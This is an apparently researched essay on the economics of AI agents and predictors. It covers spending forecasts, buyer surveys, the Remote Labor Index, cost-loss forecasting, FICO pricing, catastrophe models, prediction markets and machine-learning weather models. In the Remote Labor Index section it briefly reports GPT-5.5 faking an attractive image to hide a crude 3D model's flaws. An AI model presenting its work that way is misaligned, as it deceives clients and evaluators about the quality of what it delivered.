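How much a buyer loses by choosing advice over an agent depends mostly on how often somebody has to act on the advice. Suppose the shop is choosing a payment provider for the next five years, and a bad choice would cost it $400,000. A predictor that lowers the chance of a bad choice from 30% to 20% is worth $40,000. An agent that also fills in the forms and changes the settings might save 20 hours of staff work, worth perhaps $2,000. If its staff do that work instead, the shop gives up only about 5% of the combined benefit.

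Refunds are a different job. If the shop handles 10,000 a month, and each takes 30 seconds to decide and 90 seconds to process, its staff spend 333 hours a month on them. A predictor that made every decision instant would save 83 of those hours. If an agent decided and processed every refund, and staff rechecked one in twenty at two minutes each, the shop would save 317 hours. Even a perfectly accurate predictor would therefore save only about a quarter as much time as the agent.

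The agent's figure depends on quick checks and inexpensive mistakes. A wrong refund costs a few dollars, and the shop can correct it later. If each mistake could wipe out a customer's account, somebody would have to check all 10,000. At two minutes each, that would take 333 hours, as long as the staff spend without the agent, and the shop would save nothing. Agents are therefore worth most in work made up of many small steps that can be tested quickly and reliably, as in a good deal of programming.

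Urgency can reverse the result for rare decisions. The shop can wait a few days to choose a payment provider. Its card payments may fail only once a year, but if the failure costs $50,000 an hour, the shop loses $50,000 while an engineer spends an hour carrying out the correct repair.

The person acting also has to be able to use the answer. A surgeon deciding whether to operate can question a surprising probability, order another test and then perform the operation, which no chatbot could do. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, most of the people with a chatbot chose the wrong course of action, even though the models alone nearly always named a relevant condition.

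## What companies have gained from agents, against the forecasts

The trials in customer support and software each covered a single company. Most buyers have no trial to guide them, so they budget for agents based on market forecasts and their own expectations. By late 2026, there was enough evidence to check some of these forecasts and expectations. Analysts had underestimated spending, and buyers had expected results too soon.

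### What a market forecast counts

A market forecast applies an assumed growth rate to a starting figure. The best-known forecasts count agents only as part of AI as a whole. The research firm IDC put worldwide spending on AI solutions at $307 billion in 2025 and forecast $632 billion by 2028, according to Dubach. These figures include software, services and the hardware sold with them, for older kinds of AI as well as generative AI. IDC gives a growth rate of 29% a year, but growing from $307 billion to $632 billion in three years takes only 27% a year, so the 29% probably covers a different period.

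IDC's forecast for generative AI spending was too low. It expected generative AI's share of the total to rise from 17% in 2024 to 32% in 2028. If the share rises evenly, that implies about $64 billion of spending in 2025 and $96 billion in 2026, an increase of 50%, but Menlo's estimate of business spending rose 5.4-fold. The dollar amounts are hard to compare, because IDC includes hardware and consulting and Menlo's 2026 figure is a run rate. But OpenAI and Anthropic's own figures also show growth far above 50%, with their combined run rate rising from about $29 billion at the end of 2025 to roughly $105 billion by the following August.

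Gartner's forecast is much harder to check. Battery Ventures' *State of enterprise tech spending* (2026) quotes Gartner's total for 2026 as $2.52 trillion, a 44% increase. That growth rate implies $1.75 trillion for 2025, about $270 billion more than Gartner had forecast for that year four months earlier. More than half of the 2026 total is infrastructure, which technology companies are building partly in the hope of selling AI later.

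Categories with similar names can differ greatly in size. Gartner counted $172 billion of AI applications in 2025, while Menlo Ventures counted $19 billion of generative AI applications. Small changes in definition also affect growth rates. Menlo's *State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* originally reported that spending grew 3.2-fold in 2025. When Menlo stopped counting the cost of training models, the figure rose to 3.9-fold.

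Forecasts about agents can be even vaguer. Brainpool AI's *Specialised AI Statistics 2026*, a vendor's collection of figures, includes a prediction that 40% of business applications will contain task-specific agents by the end of 2026. To check it, someone would have to list the world's business applications and decide which of their features count as agents.

IDC and Gartner sell research to the industry they measure, and Menlo and Battery invest in it. All four have some reason to prefer a large market, which makes it more surprising that IDC's forecast was too low.

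### What buyers expected

Battery surveyed 100 senior technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees. At the dates compared in its report's chart, the share of companies with generative AI in production was 19 to 42 percentage points below the highest earlier forecast. This comparison is harsh because it uses the most optimistic survey each time, but the chart still doesn't support Battery's claim that companies "keep beating their AI timelines".

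In the same survey, 43% of respondents had deployed agents and another 44% expected to within a year. If all of them did, the total would reach 87%, but if deployment falls as far short of expectations as it did before, the total will be between 45% and 68%.

Buyers also overestimated how soon AI would reduce their workforces. In the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI said in 2025 that they expected it to shrink their workforce over the following year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had, according to *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which is based on responses from 1,719 people in 97 countries. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39%. If the same proportion of these expectations comes true, about 17% will report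 cuts next year.

| Prediction | Expected | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, generative AI spending in 2026 | Up about 50% | Up 5.4-fold, by Menlo's estimate | Too low |
| Gartner, all AI spending in 2026 | $2.52 trillion | No comparable total | Uncheckable |
| Battery's respondents, generative AI in production | Highest earlier forecast | 19 to 42 points lower | Too high |
| McKinsey's respondents, smaller workforce because of AI | 32% | 14% | Too high |

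### More agents, but no more companies reporting profit

Agents have spread among large companies. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond pilots in at least one part of the business. The figure was 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

Chatbots are still more widespread than agents. About 47% of respondents said their organizations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents and a similar share for coding agents. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, writes that companies increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software. A product treated this way can keep its customers without proving a return each year, which is encouraging for sellers of question-answering systems.

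About 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's operating profit to AI, roughly the same share as in 2025. That share would not rise if companies already gaining from AI gained more. But the share who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its impact significant also stayed flat, at about 6%, so large gains remain uncommon. Both figures cover every kind of AI and therefore can't isolate the effect of agents, and both rely on respondents' own estimates.

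Individual workers are much more positive. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, and half said it helped them make better decisions. The difference may be partly because the time one person saves is lost when their work waits for someone else, as happened with code review. People can also feel more productive than they are.

Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, but they most often reported lower costs in supply chains, service operations and manufacturing. In supply chains, about 40% of those using AI reported savings, mostly of 10% or less. Some of the savings may come from systems that forecast demand or detect faulty parts, which are closer to predictors than to agents.

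These measures could easily miss the money companies save by building software with coding agents instead of buying it. Nearly a third of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with coding agents. If the shop with the failed card payments builds its own stock-tracking program instead of paying $30,000 a year for one, it gains up to $30,000 a year, less the cost of building and maintaining the program, while a software company loses the sale.

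Of the respondents in the top 6%, 40% were scaling agents other than coding agents, compared with 15% of the others. Nearly three-quarters of the top group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. Tinkoff and colleagues present this as an example for other companies to follow. They may be right, but the top group had only 92 respondents, and a well-run, profitable company can more easily afford both agents and a reorganization.

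One in five respondents said operating costs had constrained their organization's use of AI. Among top performers, 18% had limited their use of coding agents because of cost, compared with 6% of others. These top performers evidently wanted more of a product they already used heavily, so hype alone is unlikely to explain their demand. *Enterprise AI Spend Hits $176.8B as Projects Stall*, a trade article by Blake (2026), covers a survey of more than 500 American IT and data leaders by the data company Ocient. Three-quarters reported cost increases from agents, and only 38% reported a significant return on their AI investments.

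### How many projects pay

Only 16% of Battery's respondents estimated that more than half of their AI projects had positive returns. Judging from the survey's other answers, about 30% saw returns on between a quarter and half of their projects. Another 31% saw returns on less than a quarter, and 14% had no measurable return. The average company therefore saw positive returns on at least 15% of its projects, and more likely on between a quarter and a third.

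However, only 6% of these companies had a consistent method for calculating returns across the organization, and 52% were still working one out or had no way to measure returns. Yet 62% already reported AI returns to their board or top executives.

The most famous statistic about failed AI projects comes from *State of AI in Business 2025* by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. As Brainpool AI repeats it, 95% of business pilots of generative AI had no measurable impact on profit and loss. That figure can include pilots that nobody measured and small successes at large companies, so it doesn't support the common shorthand that "95% of pilots failed". For example, if ten people test an agent and save $200,000, the saving will be invisible in the accounts of a company that earns $1 billion.

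The 95% claim also concerns generative AI in general, and it predates the late-2025 models that made long agent tasks practical. If "no measurable impact" means failure, the claim doesn't fit Battery's answers. Battery's respondents had probably approved the projects they described, so their estimates may be generous, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of at least three to fit the 95% claim.

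In 2025 Gartner forecast that companies would abandon more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. The forecast is often cited alongside the MIT figure, and Blake was still quoting it in November 2026. It has a year left to run and does not measure how many projects have already failed. Even if it comes true, agents could be a good investment overall. If a retailer tries ten projects at $100,000 each, cancels four and earns $300,000 from each of the others, it spends $1 million and receives $1.8 million.

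### Agents tested on paid work

Survey results depend on the quality of both the agents and the companies using them. A direct test is to give agents work that somebody has already paid a person to do. Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) built such a test, the Remote Labor Index, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including product designs, animated advertisements, floor plans and data analysis. The freelancers took an average of 28.9 hours per project and charged an average of $633, though half the projects cost $200 or less.

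The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

| Date | Best agent | Projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

On Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents went from failing almost every project to matching a paid professional on two in five in a little over a year. The best score has doubled roughly every three months. The latest score comes from Anthropic's own comparison, which *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports along with scores of about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The *RLI* reports that, at launch, nearly half of the failed projects had amateurish work in them and more than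 a third were incomplete.

Some of the early improvement came from giving the agents more resources. Each project had a budget of $30 at launch. By July, the budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, with up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to critique the work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Customers can provide the same resources if they are willing to pay for them.

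Whether they should depends on the failure rate. If Fable 5 spent its whole $150 budget every time, each accepted project would cost $150 ÷ 0.158, or about $950, which is more than the average professional charged. At a success rate of 41.3% and the same budget, the cost falls to about $363, well below the average fee but still above the median. Actual costs would be lower because the budget is a maximum, but this calculation leaves out the cost of checking which projects succeeded.

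Checking agents' work is difficult to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it, so a client who looked only at the picture would have missed the model's flaws.

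The index leaves out work that involves talking to clients, physical labor or results that take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect AI that scores higher to be more useful, but not necessarily able to do whole jobs.

Their employer, the research organization Epoch AI, has since tried agents on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. In November, Hong tested two newer models and four others for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

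An agent that gets two-thirds of a task right may save a lot of time or almost none. If it draws a chart correctly but leaves out the labels, a colleague can add them in a minute. If one of its early assumptions is wrong, someone may have to redo the analysis. This helps explain why most companies report no more profit than before, even though agents are improving quickly.

### Overspending or delay

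These results could mean that companies are paying for agents that don't deliver the promised benefits, or that the benefits will arrive once companies have reorganized around the technology. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners at first put the motors in buildings designed for steam engines.

Profit data so far give the sceptics some support. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found flat profit margins and flat inflation-adjusted revenue per worker at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. But competition may have forced companies to pass savings on to customers as lower prices, which would hold down both measures, so neither can show that companies gained nothing.

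More importantly, most companies may have bought too little AI for any benefit to appear in these averages. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which draws on the payments company Ramp's records of its customers' spending, reports that the median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month, or $196 a year. Even if every dollar returned five, the gain would be less than $1,000 per employee a year. The top 1% of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, or about $122,000 a year, which is more than many of their employees earn. Whether spending on that scale had paid off would be obvious in their accounts.

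These few firms account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. They are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, whose investors may tolerate losses for years. Their heavy spending therefore shows that they expect agents to be worth the money, and it could continue for some time even if they are wrong.

Plans to spend more are weak evidence for the same reason. None of Battery's respondents was cutting AI spending, and in Madrona's *Enterprise AI Report* (2026), another investor's survey, 74% of 150 decision-makers planned to increase it. Menlo Ventures calculates that every dollar spent on developing models this year is generating $1.70 of revenue, but that revenue is only what customers paid and doesn't show what they gained.

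Repeat spending is more informative, provided prices are taken into account. AI spending by Ramp's customers rose only 1.65% in October 2026, compared with the roughly 15% a month implied by Menlo's 5.4-fold annual growth. This apparent sharp slowdown coincided with a 21% fall in the average price per token. If spending on tokens grew at the same rate as AI spending overall, customers used almost 30% more tokens that month. Sellers would then see weak revenue growth while buyers got considerably more computing for their money, though not necessarily more useful work.

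Engineering teams' share of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department has fallen from a summer peak to 72%, while customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. The growth in support spending suggests that companies aren't giving up on agents, but Kharazian can't yet tell whether they are buying agents or simpler chatbots. He expects them to choose cheaper models.

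Renewals will soon provide better evidence, because contracts are getting shorter and buyers have to decide more often whether to keep paying. Battery's respondents said 64% of their software contracts had historically run for more than two years, compared with 29% now. Buyers might be avoiding long commitments because they doubt the product or because they expect a better one next year. With usage billing, a customer can renew and then barely use the product, so the amount last year's customers spend this year is better evidence than the number who renew.

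Even then, company accounts would not include the gains that go to consumers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives Americans a consumer surplus (value beyond what they pay) of $172 billion a year. Much of that probably comes from chatbots, since those are what most consumers use.

The most useful profit data would compare companies that buy many agents with companies in the same industry that buy few, starting before either group bought any. If the delay is temporary, heavy buyers that have reorganized should pull ahead in profit or output per worker. If they fall behind, or start running fewer agents even as prices drop, they probably bought too many.

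## What buyers pay for probabilities in credit, insurance and finance

Few companies can reliably calculate what their AI agents are worth. A forecast is easier to value, because a buyer who knows the costs of acting and not acting can work out how much money the forecast saves.

### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a delivery company can hire a standby crew each morning at a cost *C* of $10,000. If its regular carrier falls behind and no crew is standing by, the company suffers a loss *L* of $100,000 in penalties. When the chance of a delay is *p*, going without the crew costs *pL* on average, so the company should hire the crew when *C* < *pL*, or

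$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 10%. Meteorologists developed this cost–loss rule for users of weather forecasts, but it applies to any choice between paying for protection and taking a risk.

The carrier falls behind on one day in five. With no forecast, the company should hire the crew every day for $10,000, because never hiring it would cost an average of $20,000 a day. With a perfect forecast, it would hire the crew only on the bad days, at an average cost of $2,000 a day. A perfect forecast is therefore worth $8,000 a day.

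A real forecaster might give a 4% chance of delay on three days in four and 68% on the fourth. If these probabilities are calibrated, delays follow 4% of the low forecasts and 68% of the high ones, which averages out to the same one day in five. The company goes without the crew on the 4% days, at an average cost of $4,000, and pays $10,000 on the others:

$$0.75 \times \$4{,}000 + 0.25 \times \$10{,}000 = \$5{,}500$$

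The forecast saves $4,500 a day, or 56% of what perfect information would save.

| Probabilities given | Average daily cost | Worth per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% every day | $10,000 | $0 |
| 12% on three days in four, 44% on the fourth | $10,000 | $0 |
| 4% on three days in four, 68% on the fourth | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| 1% on three days in four, 77% on the fourth | $3,250 | $6,750 |
| 0% or 100%, always right | $2,000 | $8,000 |

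All five forecasts are calibrated, but they differ in sharpness, which is how close their probabilities are to 0% or 100%. The forecast that gives either 12% or 44% is informative, but both numbers are above the company's threshold, so the company hires the crew every day anyway. The forecast saves no money because it doesn't change that decision.

A poorly calibrated forecast can cost a company more than having no forecast. Suppose the forecaster still gives 4% and 68%, but delays occur on 15% of the days given 4% and on 35% of the days given 68%. A company that trusts these forecasts spends $13,750 a day, $3,750 more than if it had ignored them.

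The value also depends on the buyer. If the standby crew cost $1,000, the threshold would be 1%, and the company would hire it even on the 4% days. If the crew cost $75,000, the company would never hire it. The forecast is worth $4,500 a day to one customer and nothing to customers with either of these other crew costs, so no single price can capture most of its value.

### Credit scores

Lenders make a similar decision about each applicant. If a lender earns $5,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $45,000 on one that defaults, it should lend only when the chance of default is below 10%. A lender can convert a three-digit credit score into a probability of default by looking up how often past borrowers with that score defaulted.

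The best-known American credit score comes from Fair Isaac, usually called FICO. In the quarter to June 2026, FICO received $458.9 million from its scores, 41% more than a year earlier. The scores division's own expenses were $42.0 million, which gave it an operating margin of 91%. That margin excludes shared corporate costs and share-based pay. Even if the division bore all of those, its margin would be 67%.

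FICO also sells software that helps businesses approve accounts, manage customers and detect fraud. The software division had less than half the revenue of the scores division and a margin of 26%. At FICO, at least, selling predictions is a much better business than selling tools for acting on them. But the scores business is still small by the standards of AI agents, bringing in about $1.8 billion a year at the June quarter's pace, roughly an eighth of Claude Code's estimated run rate.

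Much of the recent growth came from higher prices. FICO attributed a 49% rise in score revenue from businesses mainly to higher prices for mortgage scores. In the following quarter, mortgage score revenue rose 72% although volumes fell by a high single-digit percentage (Ehsan, 2026). Revenue per score must have risen by 85% to 90%.

American mortgage lenders normally buy a "tri-merge" report, which combines a borrower's files from the three national credit bureaus, Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, and includes a score from each. In 2026 a lender could pay FICO $10 per score, or $4.95 per score plus $33 if the loan closed. On these fees alone, the second option is cheaper for lenders that close fewer than about 15% of the loans they score. But the closing fee also replaces charges for reissuing a score. Lenders had long complained about paying repeatedly for the same borrower's score in one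 transaction, according to American Banker's *FICO's new pricing program met with cautious optimism*. If reissues doubled the $10 price, the second option would be cheaper for lenders that close fewer than about 46%.

The closing fee is an attempt to capture more of the score's value. FICO (2025) justified it by pointing out that insurers, investors and rating agencies also use the score after the loan closes. Three scores at $10 each cost $30 per borrower. If they lower the lender's chance of losing $45,000 by one percentage point, they are worth $450 to the lender, or 15 times their price. According to a comment in National Mortgage Professional's *FICO’s Direct License Program Shakes Up Mortgage Credit Scoring*, all credit information makes up less than 1% of closing costs.

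### Paying for the standard

FICO can charge these prices partly because of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages from lenders. For decades, Classic FICO was the score the mortgage industry used. A lender that preferred another predictor would still have needed a FICO score to sell the loan.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has now weakened that position. In September 2026 its director, Bill Pulte, opened the rival VantageScore 4.0 to every lender that sells mortgages to them. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore* that he also accused FICO of raising the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. A 1,800% increase to $10 would imply a starting price of about 53 cents.

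The three credit bureaus jointly created VantageScore, and TransUnion has promised to keep the score's price at $0.99 through 2028. The bureaus also own the payment records used to calculate both VantageScore and FICO scores, so FICO depends on its competitors for data. The bureaus are also FICO's largest customers, accounting for 63% of its total revenue in the June quarter. When FICO offered to license its scores directly to the firms that assemble tri-merge reports, the bureaus dismissed the plan as "another price increase", according to Inman (2025).

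On September 28, the agency announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would use one pricing table for both scores. FICO's shares fell 27% the next day. FICO has since begun negotiating mortgage prices customer by customer, and it set aside $65 million for an antitrust settlement. Its chief executive, Will Lansing, told investors that the company had seen no significant loss of volume. In September, 37% of the applications that lenders created in Fannie Mae's software included a VantageScore, but FICO could have kept its volume because some lenders buy both scores. Pennymac, for example, requires both on some of its VantageScore loans.

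The single fee table also gives lenders a reason unrelated to accuracy to choose one score over another. Lenders used to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. They no longer do, so a borrower whose VantageScore is higher than their FICO score can get a cheaper loan. United Wholesale Mortgage has seen borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Rocket Mortgage found that borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing. A 99-cent score can produce these savings without predicting default any better. If it overstates the borrower's reliability, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac bears much of the cost.

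FICO's newer score is further evidence that the standard matters more than the quality of the prediction. FICO describes Score 10T as its most predictive, and claims it could qualify 5% more borrowers above the traditional cut-off. Yet lenders that pay for Classic FICO get 10T free. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not fully accept 10T yet, and their regulator is targeting September 2028 for the full rollout (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*).

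Credit scoring is a very good market for a seller of probabilities because it combines four advantages that few other predictions have together. Lenders make the same decision millions of times, and they later learn who repaid, so they can check the score's record. The data are private, and an institution the lender has to satisfy requires a particular kind of score.

### Catastrophe models and credit ratings

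Insurers use catastrophe models to estimate hurricane losses in Florida, because the worst storms are too rare for insurers to rely on their own claims. A model simulates many thousands of possible years of storms, estimates the damage to each insured building, and adds up the losses. If losses exceed $500 million in 100 of 10,000 simulated years, the estimated annual chance of such a loss is 1%. Insurers use these estimates to set prices and decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy.

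The main suppliers of catastrophe models are Verisk and Moody's. Moody's entered the business in 2021 by buying the modelling company RMS for about $2 billion. RMS had revenue of around $320 million a year, or about 0.3% of that year's insured losses from natural catastrophes, which its models help to price and which exceeded $100 billion. Verisk had revenue of about $2.9 billion in 2024, but its accounts combine catastrophe models with other products for insurers.

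Catastrophe modellers sell probabilities with little track record. Suppose a model gives a certain loss a 1% annual chance. The chance of 20 years without that loss is 82% if the model is right and 67% if the true risk is twice as high, so 20 years without it would barely help a buyer tell which is true. Buyers are paying partly for a number that insurers, reinsurers and regulators will all accept. Florida, for example, has a state commission that reviews hurricane models before insurers can use them to justify their rates.

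Credit ratings are a larger business. Moody's grades bonds from Aaa down to C according to how likely the borrower is to default and how much investors might lose. Its ratings division had revenue of about $3.8 billion in 2024, with an adjusted operating margin of about 60%. The borrower usually pays for the rating, although investors are the ones who need the prediction. If a good rating lowers the interest rate on a $500 million bond by 0.1 percentage points, the borrower saves $500,000 a year.

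Until the early 1970s, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications, but one subscriber could pass a rating on to everybody else. Charging the borrower solves that problem but gives the agency a customer who wants a high grade. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their top grades to mortgage securities that later lost most of their value. Their customers had been paying for those grades, which shows that a poor forecast can stay profitable for years when it serves as a standard.

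### Prediction markets

On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on an interest rate cut trades at 40 cents, the price implies a roughly 40% chance of a cut, and anyone can look up that price for free.

Kalshi raised $1 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $40 billion (Dawson, 2026, *Kalshi raises $1 billion to continue financial exchange expansion*). FICO was worth about $15 billion that week. Kalshi's customers mostly pay to bet, so its valuation does not show that investors see an enormous market for probabilities. Sports and "combo" contracts made up about 85% of its volume over 30 days, while finance and economics together made up less than 1% (Chernikova, 2026, *Institutional trading on Kalshi jumped 4,124% in six months*).

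A combo, or parlay, pays only if several events all happen, such as four teams winning on the same day. Kalshi counts each contract at its face value of $1, so cheap long shots make its volume look huge. According to *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026), volume reached $3.01 billion on a record Saturday in September, and long-shot parlays made up 38% of it, or more than $1.1 billion, on stakes of just $4.1 million. Buyers of those parlays paid less than half a cent per $1 contract on average. Kalshi's fees for that Saturday and Sunday came to $35.8 million, about what FICO earns from its scores in a week.

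EconoTimes' *Kalshi Parlay Fees Estimated at $400 Million, Net Losses About $609 Million* (2026) estimates that bettors have staked $7.1 billion on parlays since September 2025, paying about 5.6% of that in fees and losing another 8.6% on the bets themselves. People who wanted only the probability would have had no reason to take on either cost.

Other customers pay to reduce a risk. Greenlight Commodities, a Houston broker, arranged an environmental hedge fund's trade tied to California's auction of carbon allowances. It describes all the trades it has arranged on Kalshi as genuine hedges, typically worth $100,000 to $250,000, but it had only about five active clients. A hedge, like insurance, pays out when something goes wrong, and its buyer may know no more about the probability than anyone else.

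Buyers who pay for the information itself are harder to find. The asset manager Franklin Templeton feeds prediction-market data to an AI agent that contributes to its investment views, but it does not bet on events. Kalshi's largest rival, Polymarket, has a clearer arrangement for selling data. In October 2025 Intercontinental Exchange, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, agreed to invest up to $2 billion in Polymarket and to distribute its data to financial institutions. Most of that money buys a stake in Polymarket, so the amount does not show what the data would sell for alone.

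### Trading on a forecast

Someone who can forecast markets better than other people can usually make more money by trading on the forecasts than by selling them. Suppose a contract trades at 40 cents and a forecaster knows that the true chance is 50%. Each contract has an expected profit of 10 cents, and $1 million buys 2.5 million contracts, for a total expected profit of $250,000. If the forecaster instead sells the 50% estimate to 100 funds, the first few to trade will push the price up to 50 cents and leave no profit for the rest. The funds would expect this and pay little. They would also have reason to doubt the forecast, because the seller could have traded on it instead.

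Unlike a market forecast, a credit score can be used by one lender without becoming useless to another. FICO would also need enormous capital to profit from its scores by lending. Market forecasters sometimes sell their forecasts, for example when they lack capital or when a market is too small to absorb a large trade. Otherwise, the most valuable forecasts tend to stay inside trading firms, which earn trading profits from them instead of selling them.

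Kalshi appears to be attracting such firms. Excluding market makers, institutional trading there grew from $623 million in April 2026 to $26.3 billion in October. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova that one group of institutions profits from small traders' habits, such as overpaying for long shots. The investment firm AQR is exploring whether its models suit direct trading on prediction markets. New York City Council investigators found that individual accounts lost disproportionately more than institutional ones, according to a statement quoted in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?* (Gouker, 2026).

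Even when a seller finds customers, the customers usually keep most of the value. The delivery company would pay up to $4,500 a day for its forecast if only one firm could supply it. If a second firm offered an equally good one, competition would push the price down toward the cost of producing it, which for software may be a few cents. The seller also can't see each customer's costs and losses, so it can't easily charge more to those who benefit most. FICO's closing fee is a rough way around this, because a loan that closes is worth more to the lender than an application that doesn't lead to a loan.

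### AI forecasts of world events

General AI systems can now forecast elections, wars and economic figures well enough to compete with skilled people. ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, tests forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. It grades forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.09. In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081, while the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101.

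The institute extrapolated the trend and expected models to catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have since made large gains on many other tests, so the best may well have caught up already. Systems built specifically for forecasting were already strong in 2025, when one from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in a summer tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus.

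Accuracy alone has not produced a visible market comparable to credit scoring. Some of the value may be hidden, since a fund with an excellent AI forecaster would have good reason to keep it secret and trade on its forecasts. Outside finance, forecasts of world events lack most of what makes credit scores easy to sell. A manufacturer may decide only once whether to move a factory because of a possible war. Its competitors can give similar models the same news, and no regulator requires it to buy a forecast.

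A record also takes time to build. A buyer needs roughly 340 of a forecaster's 70% forecasts, with known outcomes, to check that they are calibrated to within five percentage points. A large lender could collect that many outcomes from a small part of its loan book. A company that gets ten such forecasts a year would need 34 years, so it would have to rely on a record from other people's questions, which may be easier or harder than its own.

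## Machine-learning weather forecasts and who pays for them

Weather forecasters can build a track record much faster than forecasters of wars or elections, because each forecast can be compared with measurements from thousands of weather stations within days. Machine-learning models now have track records that compete with those of physics-based simulations. Because these models only predict the weather, they are a good test of how much a predictor can contribute and earn.

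### How the models work

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, has reconstructed decades of hourly global weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them. The next version of this record will cover more than 75 years, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

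During training, a model receives a past state of the atmosphere and predicts temperature, wind, humidity and pressure around the globe a few hours later. Training adjusts the model to bring its predictions closer to the reconstructed weather. To make a forecast, the model starts from an estimate of the present state, predicts the weather six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast. This loop resembles an agent's scaffold, but it feeds back only predicted weather and changes nothing outside the computer.

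The first machine-learning weather models produced a single forecast and learned by minimizing squared error, which favors predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If a cold front is equally likely to arrive before or after noon, and the afternoon will therefore be either 20°C or 30°C, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 25°C, a temperature that will not occur. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, attribute the overly smooth weather maps of early models to this kind of training.

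Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures. If London exceeds 35°C in 15 of 50 futures, the forecast gives that a 30% chance. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's GenCast generates different futures by starting each 12-hour step with new random noise and repeatedly refining it into a plausible weather map.

The ensemble version of ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System, AIFS ENS, adds noise inside the network and needs only one pass per step. During training it makes two forecasts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with separate noise. Apart from a small adjustment for the size of the ensemble, *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) scores them against the actual weather *y* like this, with lower scores better:

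$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y|+|x_2-y|\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|$$

The first part penalizes error and the second rewards variety. On days with the uncertain cold front, two forecasts of 25°C always score 5. If each forecast is independently 20°C or 30°C with equal probability, the average score is 2.5. The best strategy is therefore to forecast each outcome as often as it happens, which also makes the probabilities calibrated.

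A physics-based weather model needs a supercomputer to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between millions of grid cells. GenCast, a machine-learning model, makes a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. ECMWF (2025) estimates that the single-forecast version of AIFS, its own machine-learning model, uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its physics-based model. Neither figure includes training. AIFS still needs physics-based software to estimate the current state of the atmosphere, though ECMWF has begun testing forecasts made directly from observations (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026).

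### From GraphCast to WeatherNext 3

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on about 90% of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a certain altitude three days ahead. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reported that a later model, also called GenCast, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Both percentages include wins by any margin, however small.

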